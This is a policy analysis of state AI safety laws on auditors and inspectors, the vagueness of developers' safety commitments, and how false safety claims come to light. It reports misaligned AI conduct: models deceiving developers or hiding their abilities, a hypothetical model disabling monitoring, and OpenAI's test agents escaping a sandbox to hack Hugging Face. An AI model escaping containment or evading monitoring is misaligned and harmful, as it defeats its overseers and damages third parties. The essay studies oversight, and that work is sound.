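Under the Illinois law, a developer hires its own auditor, and no public body decides beforehand whether that auditor is competent. People who want outside checking but distrust this arrangement have proposed two alternatives. A state can license verifiers before anyone relies on their work, and California took a first step toward this in September 2026. Or it can put inspectors inside the companies, either public officials or private auditors who answer to the state.

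### Licensing verifiers first

In any market for audits, a developer that wants a clean report can look for a lenient auditor, and the public may not be able to tell a lenient auditor from a strict one. If auditors need a state license, an auditor that passes a false claim risks losing its license and all its clients with it, so it has a reason to resist pressure from any one client.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a more ambitious version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better methods. Legislators do not have to write technical rules that soon go out of date.

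The original version of SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The certifiers would have assessed AI models and withdrawn certification from any that fell short. Developers would have had a strong incentive to take part, because if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

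Lawmakers removed the certificates and the presumption. They also dropped a later plan for a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI models. The enacted law sets up a process for choosing verifiers but gives developers little reason to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This at least reduces the risk that a developer could use a lenient audit to avoid liability.

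### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), while AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. Both laws use the term "covered AI audit". In the enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. (GovBuddy's own summary of the bill still describes the abandoned commission.)

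SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor who checked whether a developer's release procedure ensured that it finished its promised tests would probably be conducting a covered AI audit. An evaluator who tested whether a model could help design a pathogen probably would not, because that test examines the model and not the company's controls. The bill's definition was broader when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed it in July 2026. It then included assessments of a model under an "advanced safety standard", which might have covered the pathogen test.

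California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example for making false statements in an audit report or for lapses in cybersecurity.

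AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that lawmakers loosened the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while taking part in the audit. It also bans audits where the auditor has an interest or relationship likely to impair its independence, and it conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of these rules.

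| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert verifiers | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Deadline | January 1, 2028, for the criteria | January 1, 2029 |
| Must a checker take part? | No | Yes, to conduct a covered AI audit |
| Must a developer hire a checker? | No | No |
| What the checker reports | Its methods, governance and funding, yearly to the agency and legislature | Its audit findings, to the company it audited |
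| Main sanction for a bad checker | Loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 creates a full licence. Under SB 813, auditors must show expertise to be designated, but they can work without the designation. AB 1405 makes registration compulsory, but it appears to require only that auditors supply information and pay a fee. In 2029 a firm could therefore audit a frontier developer without the state having assessed the firm's understanding of frontier AI.

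SB 813 states that it does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". California's "new audit requirements", as described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), apply to auditors. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an early version of AB 1405 describes the purpose as giving the state a way to identify and oversee reliable auditors if a future law made audits compulsory.

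California already requires outside checks in another area of AI. The day after he signed the two auditing bills, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But nobody outside a frontier developer has to check its claims about biological weapons.

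A developer may also have a legal reason to avoid a voluntary audit, because the audit can create evidence against it. If an auditor privately told a company that it had skipped a promised test, the company could keep the report to itself, but it could hardly argue that it had acted in good faith if it then publicly claimed full compliance. The developers that most need an audit therefore have the most reason to refuse one, though careful developers may accept the risk for the sake of their reputation.

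### Support and opposition

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) that OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic had already backed compulsory audits in Illinois, so support for licensing does not imply opposition to audits.

The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies could face different rules in different places. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, and to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

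The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" in testimony that Citizen Portal reported. Its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". Any strategy of licensing first faces this problem, because a state agency will struggle to decide who can audit a frontier developer if experts do not agree on what a good audit involves. SB 813 has the agency convene working groups to identify standards, but sets no date for them to report.

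WilmerHale counts California as the third state to enact a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia, though Virginia's law only provides for a study of the idea. McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the nation.

### Putting inspectors inside companies

A licensed verifier still depends on a contract with the developer, whereas an inspector with legal authority could arrive unannounced, stay for months and question staff whom the company would not have chosen. This difference matters most for claims about internal use. Suppose a developer tells the state that the copies of its model that write code cannot disable the company's monitoring, and in March one of them does. An inspector working in the building could see the alert that week, while an auditor who came in November would depend on the company having kept the record.

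California lawmakers introduced a bill along these lines, the Assure Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

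The power to halt training would add a remedy that SB 53 lacks. However, a developer that could lose months of training has much more reason to hide problems from on-site auditors than one that risks a $1 million penalty.

The auditors' role depends largely on who chooses them and who can dismiss them. Washenko calls them "third-party" auditors, which suggests private firms rather than state employees. If the state assigned them and paid them from a fee on developers, they would work much like government inspectors. If each developer chose its own, the arrangement would be closer to the Illinois law, but with auditors who stay longer.

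The Assure Act is a long way from becoming law. California's constitution generally prevents legislators from acting on a new bill for 30 days, so hearings are unlikely before January 2027. Newsom leaves office that month, and his successor would decide whether to sign the bill.

It is one of several proposals that appeared at about the same time. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced on the same day that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker have proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as a bill to slow AI development. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026)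 reports that the Act would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to AI self-improvement. Those laboratories would also file monthly safety reports, which an independent party would have to verify.

Bonta's involvement matters because he is the only official who can sue under SB 53's false-statement rule. When he helped design a new reporting duty, he did not rely on penalties alone to keep the reports honest. He has not said that the false-statement rule is failing, however, and his bill concerns a faster-moving risk than most of those SB 53 covers. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have moved in the same direction. In a letter published by Senator Wiener's office, they called on the leading companies to agree on the pace of development and to have third parties verify the agreement.

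Congress is considering similar ideas. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it would leave stronger state laws in force. A rival bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies went further in September, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. None of these proposals has become law.

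### What a verifier should examine

A licensed verifier or a resident inspector could still do too little if the law required them only to check paperwork. Josephine Schwab, a researcher with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, makes this argument about New York in an essay on the online forum LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. She wants the state to require four kinds of assessment. The examples in the table are invented.

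| Assessment | What the assessor does | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Compares the company's conduct with its framework | The company finished a promised test two weeks after release |
| Capability replication | Repeats the company's tests of what its model can do | The company reported the best-looking of five results |
| Adversarial testing of safeguards | Attacks the safeguards as a skilled criminal would | Filters that stop simple requests fail against rephrased ones |
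| Framework adequacy assessment | Judges whether the plan could control the risks it names | The company kept every promise, but promised only a questionnaire |

The Illinois law clearly requires only the first. Schwab considers the fourth arguably the most important, because it addresses developers who keep their promises but promise little. She concedes that it is also the hardest, since there is no authoritative standard for an adequate framework. She proposes that legislators require the assessment first and let New York's new office write minimum criteria afterward. This would force the state to develop a standard, but it could also commit it to assessments before anyone knows how to do them well.

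Schwab proposes that the office accredit assessors. Developers would choose their own for perhaps 18 months while the office built the system. They could not use confidentiality agreements to keep an assessor's findings from regulators. Some assessments would take place before training, if the planned model exceeded a set computing threshold, because a test just before release is too late to prevent a dangerous capability from existing. Others would take place at intervals after release and after any critical safety incident. New York would probably need a new statute for most of this, because it is unclear whether the office could require audits under its present powers.

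She supports her case with three disasters: the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people; the painkiller Vioxx, which stayed on sale despite signs of heart risk; and the collapse of the energy company Enron. In all three, companies or their checkers were under pressure to avoid costly findings. But all three industries had official oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration regulated Boeing but delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was a licensed accounting firm that also sold Enron consulting services. The examples are therefore strong evidence that checkers need real independence, but they also show that neither a licence nor a government agency guarantees it.

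The European Union has gone further than California or New York on outside testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with few safeguards. This outside testing resembles Schwab's second and third assessments more than a compliance audit, which a company can largely leave to its own staff. The code is backed by a binding law, the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. The EU therefore relies first on evaluators the company selects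 and keeps government inspection as a backup.

### Capture, capacity and secrecy

Critics of both approaches worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. SB 813 gives AI companies an early opportunity to influence standards, because the working groups that help identify them must include the companies' engineers. Large developers could favour standards that suit their existing methods, and established auditors could favour criteria that keep out new competitors. Lawmakers partly anticipated this by requiring engineers from competing companies, along with AI safety experts, but competitors may still share an interest in making audits easy to pass.

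Resident inspectors face a more personal kind of capture because they eat lunch with the people they inspect, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work for them later at a much higher salary. To reduce this risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. Rotating inspectors would be harder in frontier AI because there are only a handful of companies and an inspector may need months to understand each one's systems.

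State capacity is a more immediate problem. Schwab writes that New York's new office lacks the necessary expertise. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended that it oversee checks at every stage of training and release, which would take far more staff than SB 813 requires. Supporters of licensing reply that the state can leave the technical work to private verifiers and concentrate on supervising them. Fees can cover much of the cost, as they do under AB 1405 and the RAISE Act.

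That reply works only if officials can tell which verifiers are good. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government judges private regulators by results, but catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful record. Suppose the developers overseen by a lax verifier have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while those overseen by a strict one have a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, the lax verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the strict one about 99%. The agency would probably see two clean records, even though one verifier had allowed ten times the risk. It would do better to test verifiers directly, for example by giving each a model with a hidden flaw and seeing which ones find it. SB 813 allows the agency to consider an applicant's methods and competence but does not require such a test. There may also be too few competent auditors to license.

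Companies fear that inspectors will leak trade secrets or model weights, and an inspector with access to every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. To reduce these risks, inspectors could work only on company premises and devices. Illinois lets developers require this of auditors. Federal law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. That law would cover the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act but not state inspectors.

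The public has the opposite worry, that inspectors will learn of a danger and tell nobody. A government that uses a company's models, or wants its own country's developers to stay ahead, may prefer to settle a problem quietly. Some findings, such as a working method for making a pathogen, should stay secret, but there is rarely a need to hide that a developer made a false claim. A law could require inspectors to publish whether each public safety claim was accurate while withholding the dangerous details. Neither of California's two new laws requires anything like this. An IVO's yearly report describes its methods, and an auditor's findings go to the company, so an attorney general might have to suspect a problem before subpoenaing the findings.

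## Are developers' commitments precise enough to be proved false?

An attorney general can penalize a developer for a false claim or a broken promise only if it was precise enough to be proved false or broken. A test log could show that a developer broke a promise to finish biological-weapon tests before release, but almost nothing could show that it broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards". In the first widely reported allegation under SB 53, which fell between these two cases, the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what the company had promised.

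### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53's main duties took effect, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a model that writes software. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, posting that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

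A High rating triggers extra safeguards. Some protect against customers who misuse the model, and OpenAI said it had activated those. Others protect against misalignment, in which the model might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards and so had broken a promise that SB 53 made binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

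OpenAI replied that the promise did not apply. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The company said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

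Under that reading, compliance depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure. It relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these tests, and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

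Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording was clear: it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

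The system card gives the critics some support. OpenAI applied a cautious standard to hacking ability, treating the model as High because it could not rule High out, but it applied the opposite standard to autonomy, treating the model as below the threshold because it had no evidence that the model was above it. The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The center's experts were using the model and may have guided it, so this does not prove long-range autonomy. But it shows how much depends on the term "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI had not defined numerically.

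### What each reading would mean in court

| | OpenAI's reading: High capability plus long-range autonomy | Critics' reading: High capability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow its own framework | No breach unless the state proves the model had long-range autonomy | Breach, whatever the company believed |
| False-statement rule | The claim of compliance is true, or at least hard to disprove | The claim is false, but the good-faith exception may protect it |

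Under the critics' interpretation of the commitment, much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own statements. OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for "a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". To show a violation under OpenAI's interpretation, the state would have to prove that the model had an ability nobody could measure reliably.

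The false-statement case is weak on either reading. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance", which is an opinion, and it had published the facts behind that opinion. The state's best evidence would be internal messages showing staff had understood the stricter reading before the release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, points out that the card's introduction describes the High rating as "activating the associated safeguards", while OpenAI admits the shortfall on a much later page. Someone who read only the introduction could be misled, but the admission is in the same document.

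If a developer's promise is unclear, a court would have to decide whether to read it in favour of the state or the developer. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they tend to interpret laws that impose punishment in favour of the defendant, which would favour the developer. A safety framework is neither a contract nor a statute, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies how to read one.

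The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over a different event, a July cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, not SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law can also cover violations of other laws. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not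 cover the attack, which may explain the choice of statutes.

A compliance audit before GPT-5.3-Codex's release would probably have exposed the ambiguity but not resolved it. An auditor would have seen a High rating, looked for the matching safeguards and asked why they were missing. OpenAI wrote that it had only "recently realized" the wording was unclear, so the question might have prompted it to amend the text or add the safeguards in time. But an auditor can't decide what a framework means, and one hired by OpenAI might have accepted the company's interpretation. The auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its proxy tests for autonomy, but not that the tests were good enough. Yearly audits, like those in Illinois or in the clause that California deleted, might also have come months after the release.

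### What assessments of the frameworks have found

Nobody appears to have counted how many of the commitments in these frameworks are precise enough to test in court. The nearest substitute is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025, revised March 2026), which scored the quality of twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median, which puts the median a little above 17%. These scores don't measure testability directly, because a low score can reflect missing content as well as vague wording. They do suggest that most developers could commit to much more by adopting practices their peers already use.

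*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on revisions, based on the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Anthropic had published nine labelled versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver had published two each, and the other five developers only one. Developers had also replaced nine files with altered text while keeping the same label or web address, and two of those alterations were material.

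Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions, six of which came after SB 53 took effect. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence, then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision made clear that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 (75%) |
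| Material changes that the developer's account did not fully identify | 252 of 392 (64%) |
| Material changes that the account did not mention even in general terms | 118 of 392 (30%) |
| Weakened commitments not fully identified | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments not fully identified | 52% |
| Changes not fully identified, before and after January 1, 2026 | 60% before, 67% after |

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, weakened commitments made up slightly under half of all material changes. The rise after January 2026 is too small, and based on too few revisions, to show that SB 53 made matters worse, though it isn't evidence of improvement either.

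Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded the texts independently, a weakness that Zhu acknowledges. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies assessed. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material but much less about whether the developer had announced them. The finding that developers mostly loosened existing commitments is therefore better supported than the exact share of unannounced changes.

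Developers have often removed the numbers from their commitments about thresholds. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024. It later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could at least try to test the first version, but the second lets the company choose which period to compare with. OpenAI also replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to its discretion, and did not mention the change in its twelve-item list of revisions.

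Even when a commitment includes a precise number, a developer can dispute which models it covers. Gallagher recounts that in August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet law, but the same argument could arise under it.

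These assessments mostly cover frameworks developers wrote voluntarily, which are not always the ones that bind them under SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for legal purposes.

### Promises that are hard to break

Because developers must follow their own frameworks, they have a reason to write vague ones. According to Gallagher, the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher concludes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

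In May 2026, OpenAI similarly named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework for SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its practices. The new document contains some promises that an outsider could test and others that almost nothing OpenAI does could break.

| Wording | Could someone prove a breach? |
|---|---|
| Changes and justifications "published within 30 days of the update" | Yes, by comparing dates |
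| Models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment | Yes, if no tests took place; hardly, if the tests were poor |
| Risk tiers estimated "where appropriate and practicable" | Only with evidence that the company thought an estimate practicable |
| "Appropriate safety mitigations" | Only in an extreme case |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | No, because doing nothing complies |

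The new framework has three tiers for hacking ability, and its definition of the second closely matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of High. But the new framework attaches no particular safeguard to that tier. If it had been in force in February, the Midas Project would have had no specific promise to accuse OpenAI of breaking.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's second allegation, made in September, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them, including for loss of control. OpenAI's framework is looser than Nolan and Forlini's description, in which OpenAI commits to assigning each model a tier in four categories. The framework contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, calls most of the loss-of-control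 tiers "exploratory", and never expressly promises to publish a model's tier. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

The allegation has a stronger basis in the statute, which requires a transparency report to summarize the risk assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI also wrote in the framework, as a statement of fact, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It should have published a summary of any such estimates, and if it made none, the statement may be false.

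Keeping a detailed voluntary policy separate from the binding framework may also protect a company less than it expects. A developer that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could still violate the false-statement rule. An attorney general might even argue that the voluntary policy is part of the binding framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote that its two documents "together describe" its practices.

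Vague language also becomes easier to disprove after a serious failure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it. If he proves this, few people would call the monitoring robust. Without a visible failure, the word could have gone unchallenged for years. Some claims are hard to test even after a failure. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, argues that they measure bounded capabilities well but are fragile evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex had a "low propensity for misalignment" is closer to a claim about hidden objectives.

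### Changing the promise first

Under both laws, a developer that expects to break a commitment can amend it instead, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers need some freedom to revise commitments as models change, but this also means that a commitment may last only until the developer finds it too hard to keep.

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, a strict promise to stop when a model crosses a line gives a company a reason to find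 that the model has not crossed it. A false finding would be worse than an open amendment, because the public can see the amendment.

How much the public sees depends on what the developer must publish. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found that Anthropic's explanation did not fully identify 58 of them. A company can explain why it loosened its policy in general without listing each promise it loosened. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. For a later, smaller Anthropic revision, such a copy showed all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries missed two.

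Old versions of a framework also need to remain available as evidence. Anthropic's list of changes to its compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three texts. Neither state's law expressly requires developers to keep earlier versions online.

A company can also revise a promise by explaining what the promise meant. OpenAI presented its February note as a clarification, not an amendment. If a court accepted that description, OpenAI would not have needed to publish a formal justification. If the court held that the note changed the promise, the earlier wording would probably still govern what OpenAI had done before the note.

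### Saying less

Liability for false statements may also discourage companies from making true ones. A company's lawyers can reduce its legal exposure by telling executives not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where no law requires them to. The good-faith exception should reassure an honest speaker, but saying nothing is safer, and companies already had commercial reasons to avoid the subject.

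The response to OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-5.3-Codex gives developers a reason to be vague. OpenAI volunteered that its wording was ambiguous, that its autonomy tests were only proxies, and that its internal monitoring fell short of its own standard. Critics then used those admissions against it. A developer that had written only "we completed our review process" would have been harder to accuse, though it might have omitted something it was required to report. No study has yet measured whether companies have become less candid since SB 53 took effect.

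Developers must cover every required topic in the mandatory documents, but a sentence on each might satisfy California's law. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that verification has little value if a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

### Pressure toward precision

New York's requirement that a framework describe each topic "in detail" could let the state act against vague language from January 2027. The attorney general could argue that "appropriate safety mitigations" is not a detailed description and seek a penalty for the deficient framework, without proving that the company broke a promise. But the act does not define "in detail", and a long description of a process may still contain no measurable threshold. Even a modest New York standard could affect what developers publish in California if they use one framework for both states.

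OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of its safety plan under the EU's code of practice. Zhu notes that the code requires signatories to record how and why they changed their plans, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office can therefore compare versions even when the public cannot.

Customers and rivals put less reliable pressure on developers. Buyers may care little about catastrophic risk, and the company that promises most can lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the weaker policy by saying the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Rules that apply to every developer would reduce that disadvantage, which may be one reason large companies sometimes ask for them. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California's rules to go beyond reporting, according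 to Fortune (2026).

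## Would anyone discover a false safety claim?

A developer that makes a false safety claim, even a precise one, risks a penalty only if someone discovers it and an attorney general hears about it. Neither California nor New York routinely sends anyone to check developers' claims. Officials rely on employees, reports the developer files, outsiders who study its models and documents, and whatever they can subpoena once they suspect a problem.

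### What each route can reveal

| Source | What the model can do | How well safeguards hold | Whether the developer followed its framework | What risk internal use poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Results missing from the system card | Weaknesses that staff found | Skipped or late steps | Gaps in monitoring, near misses |
| Incident reports | Abilities that contributed to serious harm | Failures that led to serious harm | Breaches connected with an incident | Serious harm, or a model that deceives its developer |
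| Internal-use summaries | An occasional conflict with a public claim | Little | Little | The developer's conclusions, without most of the evidence |
| Watchdogs and independent researchers | What the public version can do | Results of attacks on the public version | Conflicts between published documents | Almost nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Results with filters off, if the developer allows it | Results of skilled attacks | Only what their contract lets them see | Only what they can examine inside the company |
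| Subpoenas | Test records | Test records | Dated logs, approvals and messages | Any logs and alerts the company has kept |

Employees are the only people likely to know about all four kinds of claim before anything goes wrong. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the act, or a serious danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. But it protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out a marketing employee who learns that a published test result is wrong. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

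This gap is smaller for false statements because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and a materially false safety claim is a violation. Contractors, including many red-teamers, generally have neither protection.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. If one of them warned that a published claim was false and the company repeated the claim anyway, the company would struggle to show good faith. But an attorney general would still need a reason to ask for the warning.

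Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and few events qualify. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and officials may redact the information they pass to legislators and the governor. A researcher who might notice that an incident contradicted a system card will probably never see the report.

The summaries of internal risk have a different weakness because the developer writes them. An official could use them to catch a company that told the state one thing and the public another, but they wouldn't reveal a false account that the company gave to both. In California, the attorney general might not even receive the summaries.

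Watchdogs can check a safety claim only against information they can access. The Midas Project, for example, based its case over GPT-5.3-Codex on facts that OpenAI had published. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

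Officials can subpoena nearly everything a company has written down, but they usually need one of the other routes to learn which company to investigate and what to ask for.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best public evidence of how much a developer can miss about its own systems. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in what it believed was a secure sandbox, an isolated set of virtual computers meant to contain the models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The models still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

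Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and, according to KQED, its staff had stopped it several days before OpenAI traced it to the hacking tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own network on July 19. OpenAI connected this activity to the intrusion on July 20, nine days after its agents had first broken into Hugging Face's servers, and announced the link on July 21.

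In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) still described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". Its August account revealed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what that team had seen, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

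The public had little chance of discovering the problem beforehand. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report about it. Any summary of the model's risks that OpenAI sent to the state would have been confidential, and it would have been wrong about the test environment if it had been based on what the company's leaders believed.

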